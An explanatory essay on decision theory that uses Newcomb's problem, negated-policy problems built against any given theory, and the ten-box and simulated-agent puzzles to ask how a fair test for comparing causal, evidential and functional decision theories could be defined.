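# Pathological decision problems and the search for a fair test of decision theories

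## Decision problems, decision theories and what counts as doing well

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person and sometimes a computer program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the orthodox view, which is that the agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes that option. Rival decision theories differ on what "the probability of this outcome if I take this option" means.

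Philosophers compare rival decision theories largely by inventing cases and asking whose followers do best. But for any decision theory, someone can describe a case that rewards people for doing something other than what the theory recommends. If all such cases count, no theory is best in every case. The literature calls a case pathological if it is so rigged that failing on it is no mark against a theory. Anyone who excludes cases on this ground needs a way to recognise them.

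### How a theory and a problem fit together

A decision problem describes the available actions and how outcomes depend on the agent. A decision theory is a rule that takes such a description and returns an action, though some theories return a set of permitted actions or probabilities over actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the goal as a precise process that starts from a problem description and ends with the best available decision.

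In everyday decision problems, the facts an agent needs to consider don't depend on who the agent is. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, which is the same whoever is deciding, so the problem can be described the same way for any agent.

Other problems are fully specified only once we know which agent faces them. A predictor has studied the agent, or holds a copy of its program, and sets the payoffs according to what it expects the agent to do. The outcome then depends on a forecast of the same reasoning the agent uses to choose. The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe programmers who know a program's inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

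### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem with a predictor comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A being has a long record of correctly predicting people's choices, including choices in this very situation. The agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). The being has already made its prediction. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

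| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. An option that does better than another in every state of the world dominates it, and it seems hard to justify picking a dominated option. But if the predictor is good, nearly everyone ends up in the top left or the bottom right cell, and of these people the one-boxers are far richer.

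Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs what an act is evidence for. An agent following it asks what outcome to expect on learning that it had taken the act. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is conclusive evidence of a full box and two-boxing of an empty one, so the comparison is $1,000,000 against $1,000. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, the sums are:

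- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

EDT recommends one box in both versions. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value on the evidential calculation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, just better than chance.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause. The being has already made its prediction, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the box. The agent therefore assigns some probability *q* to the box being full and uses the same *q* for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Because this holds for every value of *q*, CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. Its followers earn $1,000 when the predictor is perfect. When it is 90% accurate, they average $101,000, because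 one time in ten the being wrongly predicts that they will one-box and fills the box.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes an alternative to both theories. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running, or accurately modelled, in more than one place. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Because the predictor made its forecast by modelling the procedure, the agent treats the forecast as varying with the output. If the procedure outputs "one box", the box is probably full, and the expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, at $1,000,000 with a perfect predictor and $900,000 with a 90% accurate one.

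CDT and FDT disagree about what an agent would have gained by choosing differently. Suppose a CDT agent who understands itself well faces the 90% predictor. It knows that it will take both boxes, so it puts the chance of a full box at 10% and expects $101,000, the same figure that an FDT agent would calculate for two-boxing. But the CDT agent says that one-boxing would have been worth $100,000, because the box would still have had a 10% chance of being full, while the FDT agent says $900,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think the perfect-predictor version shows the CDT answer to be a mistake, since the CDT agent must imagine a predictor that never errs making an error in this case. Defenders of CDT disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts their case, an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both, even when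 the prediction is certain to be accurate.

Argument has never settled the question. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick's observation that nearly everyone he asked thought the answer to the puzzle was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. When Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, his readers' letters favoured taking one box by 5 to 2.

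EDT and FDT agree in Newcomb's problem but can disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. Standard EDT recommends against it because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT recommends smoking because abstaining would not remove a lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the agent has no reason to treat it as varying with the decision. Refined versions of EDT can also recommend smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same refinements make them recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

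FDT had two forerunners, and much of the argument about pathological problems developed in discussions of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) has the agent choose as if it were fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) does the same, but also has the agent settle in advance how to respond to everything it might observe.

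### Acts and policies

An act is what an agent does on one occasion. A policy is the agent's full disposition to act, which covers what it would do in response to each observation it might make.

For most purposes the distinction doesn't matter. A doctor who works out the best treatment for each test result has also worked out the best policy, because how a patient fares doesn't depend on what the doctor would have done given a different result.

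This no longer holds when the problem includes a predictor. In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the big box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent can see that the big box is full or that it is empty, and has two possible acts in each case, which makes four policies. Their payoffs against a perfect predictor are as follows.

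| If the big box is full | If the big box is empty | What the agent finds | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| take only the big box | take only the big box | full | $1,000,000 |
| take only the big box | take both | full | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take both | empty | $1,000 |
| take both | take only the big box | empty | $0 |

Suppose the agent compares acts after looking. If it sees a full box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only that one yields $1,000,000, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking both. But an agent disposed to do that will never see a full box. It will find an empty one and leave with $1,000. If the agent compares policies instead, the best one is to leave the $1,000, because the million will then be there. FDT and UDT recommend this even to an agent that can already see the million. No policy earns $1,001,000, so that amount does not appear in the table of earnings.

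So what an agent would do in a situation can determine whether it ever gets into that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure but is less artificial. A driver who is very good at spotting lies finds a traveller dying in the desert and will give them a lift to town only if they will really pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. A traveller who reasons that way, and knows it, cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert.

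Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing by policy can only help, since an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that reacts to its observations, but not vice versa. This seems right as a claim about earnings, provided the agent calculates them from its situation before the observation. It is less clear whether the argument settles what is rational for someone who already sees two full boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that most people would say to take both. Comparing theories is also more complicated because an agent's payoff can depend on an act it performs or on one it would have performed in circumstances that never arose.

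### What it means to do well

Comparing decision theories by how well their followers do requires setting luck aside. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has done well in one sense, but the ticket was still a bad purchase. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore measure the average utility an agent would get if it faced the same problem many times. By that measure, one-boxers do better than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of CDT accept this but reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

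By this measure, an ambitious goal is to find a decision theory whose followers are at least as well off as any other agent in every "fair" decision problem. Skalse (2021) describes this goal in order to attack it in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*. Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be a general-purpose theory that matches or beats all its rivals on fair problems, if someone can define fairness precisely. They report that they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

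The hope depends on the restriction to fair problems, as a case known as Discrimination shows. The predictor offers the usual two boxes, with $1,000 always in the first, but it now inspects the agent's way of deciding. The second box is empty if the agent runs TDT and holds $1,000,000 if the agent runs anything else.

Nothing the agent chooses can affect the contents of the boxes, so a TDT agent should take both, just as a CDT agent would. The TDT agent leaves with $1,000 and the CDT agent with $1,001,000. They made the same choice for much the same reason, and the TDT agent got a million dollars less because it is a TDT agent. It would be odd to conclude that TDT gives bad advice here, since no other choice would have earned the agent more. Replacing "TDT" in the description with "CDT", "FDT" or the name of any other theory creates a problem that puts that theory's agents at the same disadvantage.

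A decision problem can also make a silly theory look good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells the agent to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor that rewards exactly the people who follow it. If winning there counted in the theory's favor, we would have some reason to treat alphabetical order as a principle of rational choice. If every describable problem is allowed as a test, each theory loses to some rival on some problem, and we learn nothing from those losses about how good its advice is.

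Some problems therefore have to be excluded, and a defender of a decision theory needs grounds for choosing which. Excluding all the far-fetched ones would remove too much, because Newcomb's problem is far-fetched, and so are most of the cases that taught philosophers where their theories differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory holds that decision theory should cover all possible problems, realistic or not. A better criterion would exclude problems like Discrimination, which pays agents for their method of deciding, and keep Newcomb's problem, where the predictor considers only whether the agent will take one box or two. But this criterion would not exclude Skalse's own problem cases, which penalise an action because a particular theory recommends it, regardless of which theory the agent follows. Skalse insists that anyone who wants to exclude these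 cases must supply a principle for doing so.

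## How to build a problem that a given theory fails

It takes four steps to build a problem that a given decision theory T fails. We assume for now that T always recommends exactly one action.

1. Write a description of a problem with two or more actions and two prizes, one larger than the other. The description states that the smaller prize goes with whatever T recommends in this very problem, and the larger prize with everything else.
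2. Run T on the finished description and note the action it returns.
3. Put the smaller prize on that action and the larger prize on all the others.
4. Show an agent the description and let it choose.

Suppose an agent can press a red button or a green one. The button that T recommends pays $1 and the other pays $2, so T's followers get $1 less than anyone who does the opposite. This is a negated-policy problem, which forum writers call an "evil" problem. The theory that wins here need not be silly, because it can agree with T everywhere else and add one clause for this case. However, someone can then build a negated-policy problem against the amended theory too.

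In 2012, drnickbone, a user of the forum LessWrong, published two similar problems in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Skalse's later schema applies to any theory.

### Why the self-reference is harmless

The description sets prizes according to what T recommends in the problem it describes. This is not circular if T is computable, meaning that some program accepts any problem description and returns T's recommendation after finitely many steps. The description is a finite text that states the rule for placing the prizes but not where they end up, so the problem-setter can finish writing it before knowing what T recommends. Running T on the finished text then produces the recommendation, which determines where the prizes go. The text can also refer to "this very problem" without endless nesting, since a program can be written to have access to its own code.

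T could still run forever if it computed its recommendation by running itself on the same text, because each run would start another. The setter could not then place the prizes, but T's followers would have no advice either. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* thinks this may be the best possible result for a theory, since it would be right whenever it gave an answer and would give none to the problem built against it. A setter who could tell which computations run forever could also penalise the lack of an answer, though no ordinary program can tell this in every case.

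The setter only needs to compute T's recommendation. In Newcomb's problem, someone has to forecast what a particular agent will do, and sceptics can doubt whether that is possible. Here, as Skalse points out, the setter doesn't need to know who will walk into the room or what theory they follow. It is hard to object that nobody could compute T's output, because an agent that uses T must be able to compute it.

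Some theories give different advice to agents with different beliefs. For these, Skalse writes the agent's prior (its probabilities before it sees any evidence) into the rule, so that the prizes depend on what T permits for an agent with that prior. The setter then has to know the prior too.

### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse calls the theory under attack XDT and the problem DP(XDT). The agent may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

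Because theories sometimes permit more than one action, there are three cases.

| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of XDT gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, a rival theory, YDT, reverses XDT's advice, and YDT's followers earn $1,000 more. In the third case, the opaque box is empty, so a follower of XDT who takes it with probability *p* averages $1,000 × (1 − *p*), while a follower of YDT takes the transparent box and gets $1,000 for certain. XDT also permits its followers to take the transparent box for certain, and those who do are as well off as anyone. But the case still refutes the claim Skalse set out to refute, that following XDT guarantees an agent will do at least as well as every other agent.

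A defender could repair this by adding a clause to XDT that tells followers to take the transparent box in DP(XDT). Skalse's answer is that the amended theory, XDT+, has its own problem, DP(XDT+). (Skalse's own discussion of this repair has the successful follower taking the opaque box and finding $2,000 there, but under the stated rule that box is empty.)

The three cases leave out theories that permit nothing. Ratificationism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed, permits only choices that still look best when the agent supposes it has settled on them. An agent who knows that it follows XDT can find that neither box passes this test. If it settles on the transparent box as the only one XDT permits, the opaque box holds $2,000 and looks better. If it settles on the opaque box, that box is empty and the $1,000 in the transparent box looks better. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory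 theory always permits at least one action, which rules out plain ratificationism but not refinements of it that always give an answer.

Some standard complaints about Newcomb's problem do not apply to DP(XDT). Causal decision theorists can say that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gave them better options, and that one-boxers chose badly among those options. In DP(XDT), the boxes have the same contents for everyone, and each action has the same consequences whoever performs it. The problem is also winnable, because in each case some available action pays at least as much as any other.

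Yet XDT could not have collected the $2,000 by giving different advice, because the money is in the opaque box only if XDT forbids taking it. Recommending the transparent box earns XDT's followers $1,000, and recommending the opaque one earns them nothing, so the transparent box is the best recommendation XDT can give. Skalse grants that one could reasonably call that recommendation right. But YDT's followers do not seem to be making a mistake when they take the opaque box, and Skalse considers whether followers of the two theories face the same problem.

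### A simulated TDT agent

The first of drnickbone's problems looks much more like Newcomb's. Omega, the forum's usual name for a predictor that never errs or lies, presents box A, which holds $1,000, and box B. Before the agent came in, Omega simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. Omega tells the agent this rule but not what the simulated agent did.

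| | Agent takes only box B | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated TDT agent took only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Simulated TDT agent took both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent that runs TDT regards its own choice and the simulated choice as outputs of one algorithm, so it can end up only in the top left or bottom right cell. It prefers the top left, takes box B alone and earns $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as it always does, and earns $1,001,000, because box B is full when the simulated TDT agent leaves box A behind. An EDT agent can earn the same by working out what the simulated agent must have done. The $1,000 in box A is an arbitrary figure. If Omega puts nearly $1,000,000 there instead, everyone except the TDT agent can earn almost twice what the TDT agent does.

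According to drnickbone, this problem is at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the payoff depends on which boxes the agent takes and not on how it decides. Unlike the predictor in Discrimination, Omega never inspects the agent in the room. One commenter in the thread argued that the problem still discriminates, but less obviously, because the contents of box B vary with the agent's choice if the agent runs TDT and are already settled if it doesn't.

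The problem also departs from the four-step recipe in a way that lets TDT avoid losing to its rivals. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, the simulated agent would take both, box B would be empty, and nobody could earn more than $1,000. Each TDT follower would then earn $999,000 less. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone's follow-up post, considers whether TDT agents might do this on the ground that a theory that never loses to a rival will eventually spread. The post does not endorse the strategy, which would fail against a true negated-policy problem because, whatever T recommends, another option has a better prize.

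A less costly plan is for the agent to work out whether it is the one in the simulation. If it can prove that it is not, it takes both boxes. Otherwise it takes only box B. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a code comment giving the program's name, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice cannot tell herself apart from the simulation, so she takes only box B. Bob can see that his code differs from hers, predict that she takes only box B, and safely take both.

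This helps Bob but not Alice, who still does worse than a CDT agent would. Such programs might also fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. TDT agents are supposed to cooperate there because they see their choices as linked, but if small differences in code break the link, each program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself. A commenter on the original post replied that Alice and Bob can still reason alike and cooperate, because they are in mirror-image positions in the dilemma, each facing a program that differs from it only by a comment. In the box problem their positions differ, because the simulated agent had Alice's code and not Bob's. The reply seems right for this pair, though drnickbone wanted a formal analysis before relying on it in general.

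Omega can also defeat the plan by withholding the code and announcing only that it drew the simulated agent at random from all TDT programs. Then no TDT agent can rule out being the simulated one, so they all take one box and CDT agents earn $1,000 more.

### A coin flip that gives both theories the same odds

Omega doesn't have to simulate a TDT agent every time. Suppose it draws the simulated agent from a population in which a share *s* runs TDT. If TDT recommends one box rather than two, the chance that box B is full rises by *s*. This adds *s* × $1,000,000 to the expected payoff of TDT's followers, who give up the $1,000 in box A. So TDT recommends one box whenever *s* is above one in a thousand, and agents who take both boxes still do better.

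One version from the discussion makes the treatment of the theories exactly equal. Omega flips a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. As before, box B holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took one box and nothing if it took both. CDT recommends both boxes and TDT recommends one, so box B is full only on tails. The averages are:

- TDT agent: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
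- CDT agent: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

(A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* miscalculates the CDT figure as $500,500.) A TDT agent cannot do better by taking both boxes as a CDT agent does, because box B would then always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

This problem is hard to call biased against TDT, because both theories have the same chance of being the one Omega simulates, and the same rule determines what the boxes contain for both. The commenter who described it concluded that "fair" is the wrong label for what separates these problems from the rest. In these problems, the best a given agent can do may be worse than the best any agent can do.

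Another commenter replied that CDT has not outperformed TDT in any sense that counts in its favour. In the commenter's view, CDT makes a mistake but loses less by it than TDT does. The commenter based this on comparing what any two theories would earn if Omega simulated each of them half the time.

| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Your theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
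| Your theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers are $499,000 better off on average if it recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT agents average $501,000 because TDT agents leave box A alone, and they would average $1,000,000 if CDT also recommended leaving it. A defender of CDT can answer that no agent in the room controls what Omega simulated earlier, which returns to the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem. But even someone who sides with TDT in that disagreement has to accept that the theory they think gives better advice leaves its followers $1,000 poorer than CDT's. So if this problem is a legitimate test, the fact that a theory's followers earn less than a rival's does not by itself show that its advice is bad.

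### Ten boxes, and why randomising doesn't help

In the problems so far, the simulated agent's choice is definite. An agent that chooses at random is harder to exploit. Suppose Omega simulates the agent once and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent did not take. An agent that always makes the same choice always loses. If the agent instead tosses a coin that Omega cannot foresee, the real toss differs from the simulated one half the time, and the agent wins the $100 when it does. No other agent can do better, because the location of the money is random.

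drnickbone's second problem removes this defence. Omega presents ten boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and the agent must take exactly one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and found the box that the agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie for least likely, Omega picks the one with the lowest number. The money is in that box.

The same rule works against any theory T and with any number of boxes *n*. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ* be the probabilities with which T takes each box. They add up to 1, so their average is 1/*n* and the smallest is at most 1/*n*. The money is in a box that T takes with the smallest probability, so T wins with probability at most 1/*n*.

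T's followers reach this limit only if they take every box with equal probability. All the boxes then tie, so Omega puts the money in box 1. A follower of any other theory can run T, see that the probabilities are equal, and take box 1 for $1,000,000. T's followers average at most $100,000 with ten boxes and $1,000 with a thousand. If T never randomises, Omega puts the money in a box they never take, and they win nothing.

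The tie-breaking rule matters because it lets other agents do better than T's followers. If Omega broke ties at random, a theory that spread its choices evenly would still win only one time in *n*, but so would everyone else. Because Omega always picks the lowest-numbered of the tied boxes, anyone who can work out T's probabilities knows where the money is. T's followers know too, but if T told them to take box 1, that box would no longer be the least likely one.

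*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* proposes a way around the 10% limit. Each TDT program could calculate a favourite number, 1 or 2, from its own code, so that about half of all programs get each number, and then take the box with that number. If the simulated program's favourite is 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero and Omega puts the money in box 2. If its favourite is 2, the money goes in box 1. A TDT agent that doesn't know which program Omega simulated then wins half the time, and a CDT agent in the same position can't do better.

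This doesn't contradict the 1/*n* limit, which applies to the exact program that Omega simulated. That program now wins nothing, since it always takes an empty box. TDT agents as a group do better because Omega has simulated only one of them. Omega can respond by simulating many randomly chosen TDT agents and finding the box that they are collectively least likely to take. The same argument then applies, with *p*₁ to *pₙ* standing for averages over the group, and a randomly chosen TDT agent again has at most a 10% chance of winning.

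Omega doesn't have to mention TDT. In the last variant in the post, Omega simulates agents drawn from its best projections of the future, in proportion to their numbers. If TDT has become the dominant theory by then, almost all of these agents run TDT, and agents that follow TDT today face the same odds as before. A theory could therefore become the target of such a problem just by being popular.

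The rival is certain to win only if it can compute T's probabilities exactly. drnickbone imagines TDT agents making themselves very slightly less likely to pick one box than any other, using a calculation that only they and Omega can carry out. CDT agents would see an apparent ten-way tie, take box 1 and usually be wrong.

One participant in the discussion of the original post compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some true sentence unprovable, and adding that sentence as an axiom leaves another true sentence unprovable. Similarly, one can change a decision theory to get its own problem right, but the changed theory will have a new problem. The participant doubted that a definition of fairness could exclude all these problems, because that would be like proving that arithmetic is complete except for sentences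 like Gödel's, and they knew of no formal definition of such sentences. Others concluded, more modestly, that these problems are useless for ranking theories. A later proof in provability logic makes the comparison more precise.

### Whether the trick needs a sudden jump

In the ten-box problem, a tiny change in T's probabilities can move the whole million from one box to another. This jump may be the source of the trouble. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested making Omega estimate the probabilities by running the simulation many times. Omega could then never confirm an exact tie, its behaviour would change gradually with the probabilities, and T might be able to find a stable best choice.

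The reply was that Omega might prove the tie by examining where the simulated program uses random numbers. If that was too hard, Omega could treat the boxes as tied whenever a billion runs showed no significant difference between them. The TDT agent might then win slightly more than 10% of the time, though the commenter had not worked out the details. This second method already avoids a true jump, because with a fixed number of runs, the chance that the money lands in a given box changes smoothly, if steeply, with the agent's probabilities.

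The computer scientist Paul Christiano raised the same question about a later, formal version of the construction. He had first suggested that an optimal theory might still be possible if agents could randomise unobserved, and the ten boxes were a reply to that suggestion. Christiano thought they relied on a computational trick, because the rival has to compute for longer than the theory it beats. He also wondered whether the payoffs had to depend discontinuously on T's decision.

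He withdrew this last suggestion after noticing that a version of Newcomb's problem causes the same trouble without any jump. Suppose that box B holds the million with probability *p*, where *p* is the probability that a UDT agent takes one box after hearing that a CDT agent will take both. Both agents always take box B, so each collects an average of *p* × $1,000,000 from it. The CDT agent always gets the $1,000 in box A as well, while the UDT agent gets it only when it takes both boxes, which has probability 1 − *p*. The averages are:

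- UDT agent: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000
- CDT agent: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both amounts rise linearly with *p*. The UDT agent does best at *p* = 1, where it earns $1,000,000 and the CDT agent earns $1,001,000. Knowing what the CDT agent will do doesn't help the UDT agent, because copying the CDT agent would empty the box. So a ban on discontinuous payoffs would exclude the ten-box problem as drnickbone described it, but not this one.

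### Failing by one's own forecast

The rule that defeats T in the ten-box problem also works when no theory is named and no rival is present. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions. The believing part assigns probabilities to everything, including what the deciding part will do. A decision is counterfactually bad if the believing part expects a larger reward supposing the agent does something else.

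Hoang assumes that the believing part gives every available option a probability above zero. Without this assumption the comparison can't be made, because the laws of probability don't determine what would follow from an event that one is certain won't happen. The theorem is that for any number of options *n*, there is a decision problem in which every such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to its own decision being counterfactually bad.

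The proof again uses *n* boxes. The agent is certain that Omega shares its data and prior, and that Omega can therefore calculate the probability the agent gives to taking each box. Omega puts a reward of 1 in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is 1/*n* or less and leaves the others empty. Such a box must exist because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can repeat Omega's calculation, so it knows which box holds the reward, but it gives itself at most a 1/*n* chance of taking that box. With ten boxes, it is at least 90% confident that it is about to choose badly. If the agent is very confident, but not certain, that Omega has its data and prior, this minimum confidence falls slightly below 1 − 1/*n*.

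Hoang's problem uses the same arithmetic as drnickbone's, but the failure is different. In a problem built with the four-step recipe, the target theory's followers earn less than someone else. In Hoang's problem, the agent expects to fall short by its own standards, whether or not anyone else does better. Omega must know what the agent believes about itself here, whereas to target a theory it must compute the theory's output. Hoang's conclusion is weaker in one respect, since it concerns only what the agent expects. The part of the agent that decides might still take the right box, even though the part that forms beliefs thought this unlikely.

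Hoang concludes that always choosing what one's own beliefs favour is a property that a decision procedure can have in many problems but not all, so it cannot itself be a decision procedure. An apparent exception is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which is optimal in this sense. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because Hutter's framework assumes that the reward for an action doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought it was to take that action. More generally, the environment can respond to what the agent has done but not to the policy behind it. Hoang considers this unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it acts in, since something else in that world could study it. The restriction would also be too strong as a test of fairness, because it forbids a predictor who fills the boxes by examining the agent's policy,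 and so would exclude Newcomb's problem as well as the ten boxes.

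## Fairness as dependence on behaviour alone

On a more popular and more permissive view than Hutter's, a fair problem rewards or punishes agents only for what they do, not for how they came to do it.

*Fair problem class*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2017, explains fairness with two offers. The first pays $10 to any agent that chooses X and nothing to any agent that chooses Y. It is fair because the agent's reasons don't affect the payment. The second pays $10 only to an "alphabetizing agent", which chooses X because X comes first in the alphabet. It is unfair because an agent that chooses X for the money does the same thing and gets nothing.

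How much a test of this kind excludes depends on what counts as something an agent does.

### Actions, decisions and policies

On the narrowest view of fairness, the only facts about the agent that may affect the payoff are the actions it has already taken. Yudkowsky calls such problems action-determined. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is one example. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent acts.

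A defender of CDT could argue for stopping here, on the grounds that the purpose of decisions is to bring about good results through one's actions, so a predictor that pays people for a forecast decision is as arbitrary as one that pays them for believing the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver wants his money and can get it only by working out which travellers will pay. He has no interest in rewarding any way of thinking.

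Yudkowsky therefore prefers a wider class of problems, which he calls decision-determined. In these, the payoff may also depend on what sort of choice the agent makes, so an accurate forecast of the choice can affect the payoff before the agent acts. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the payoff depends only on whether the agent takes one box or two, which matters both when the being fills the box and when the agent chooses. The payoff can also involve chance. If the being fills the box for a random 90% of one-boxers, some will find it empty, but they all had the same odds.

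Strictly speaking, Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails this test. In a footnote, he adds that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will decide by something like a coin toss. Someone who takes only the opaque box because of a coin toss therefore does worse than someone who makes the same choice after thinking.

The test applies to how the payoffs are determined, not just to the results so far. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. By coincidence, everyone who took B had a gene that makes it dangerous, and people without the gene would be ill for only a day. The outcome depends on the gene as well as the choice, so the problem isn't decision-determined, even though everyone who made the same choice has fared alike.

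Yudkowsky and Soares defend the line between decisions and methods by arguing that agents can reasonably complain that they have no say in which decision procedure they run, but not that they have no say in what they choose. This is less clear for an agent that can rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere that if such an agent were threatened with disaster unless it chose alphabetically, it could add a clause to do so on that one occasion. He still doesn't think the case shows a flaw in the agent's original way of deciding.

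The most generous version lets payoffs depend on the agent's whole policy. *Fair problem class* takes this view, allowing payoffs to depend on "choices and policies". Counterfactual Blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, shows the difference this makes. A researcher who can perfectly predict a stock-trading program has built a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus activates after a day unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the program would pay. A program that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while one that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing.

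This problem is not decision-determined under Yudkowsky's definition, which covers only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point, because a program that would refuse the demand never has to decide. A test based on policies admits the problem because the payoff depends on how the program would respond to the demand, not on why.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar informal standard for FDT, under which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They count a similar blackmail problem among FDT's successes, so "behaviour" must include responses to messages that may never arrive.

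Yudkowsky and Soares use the words "at hand" to exclude any problem that punishes an agent for behaving rationally in a different one. Without those words, a problem could count as fair while in effect penalising agents for running CDT. For example, a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. This payment depends on behaviour, but it excludes CDT's followers almost as reliably as a brain scan would.

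The following table shows which problems each test admits.

| What the payoff may depend on | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual Blackmail | Penalty for running CDT | Prize for choosing alphabetically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions already taken | no | no | no | no |
| The decision, including forecasts of it | yes | no | no | no |
| The whole policy in this problem | yes | yes | no | no |

The last column concerns a prize for the method of choosing. A prize for picking the alphabetically first option, whatever the reason, passes all three tests.

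These tests can also exclude ordinary-looking situations. A real driver in Parfit's hitchhiker would judge the traveller by blushes and stammers, and some people blush more than others however honest they are. Yudkowsky accepts that the real-life version is not purely decision-determined. A harder case from a forum discussion uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose the responder gives in to a demand for $9 out of $10 when the proposer is a rock, which refusing cannot influence, but refuses the same demand from a reasoning player in order to discourage such demands. The rock and the player made the same demand and got different results, so the game is unfair by this standard. Yet a responder might behave like this because it follows a theory such as FDT, so playing against a follower of the theory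 can itself count as an unfair test.

### Why the negated-policy problem passes

If theory T recommends red in the example of the red and green buttons, red pays $1 and green pays $2. The setter ran T to place the prizes, but the result was the same whoever was about to choose. Anyone who presses red gets $1, whether they follow T or like the colour.

The negated-policy problem therefore meets even the narrowest standard, since the only fact about the chooser that affects the payoff is which button they press. Making the definition strict enough to exclude Newcomb's problem, which most people in this debate want to keep, still doesn't exclude it.

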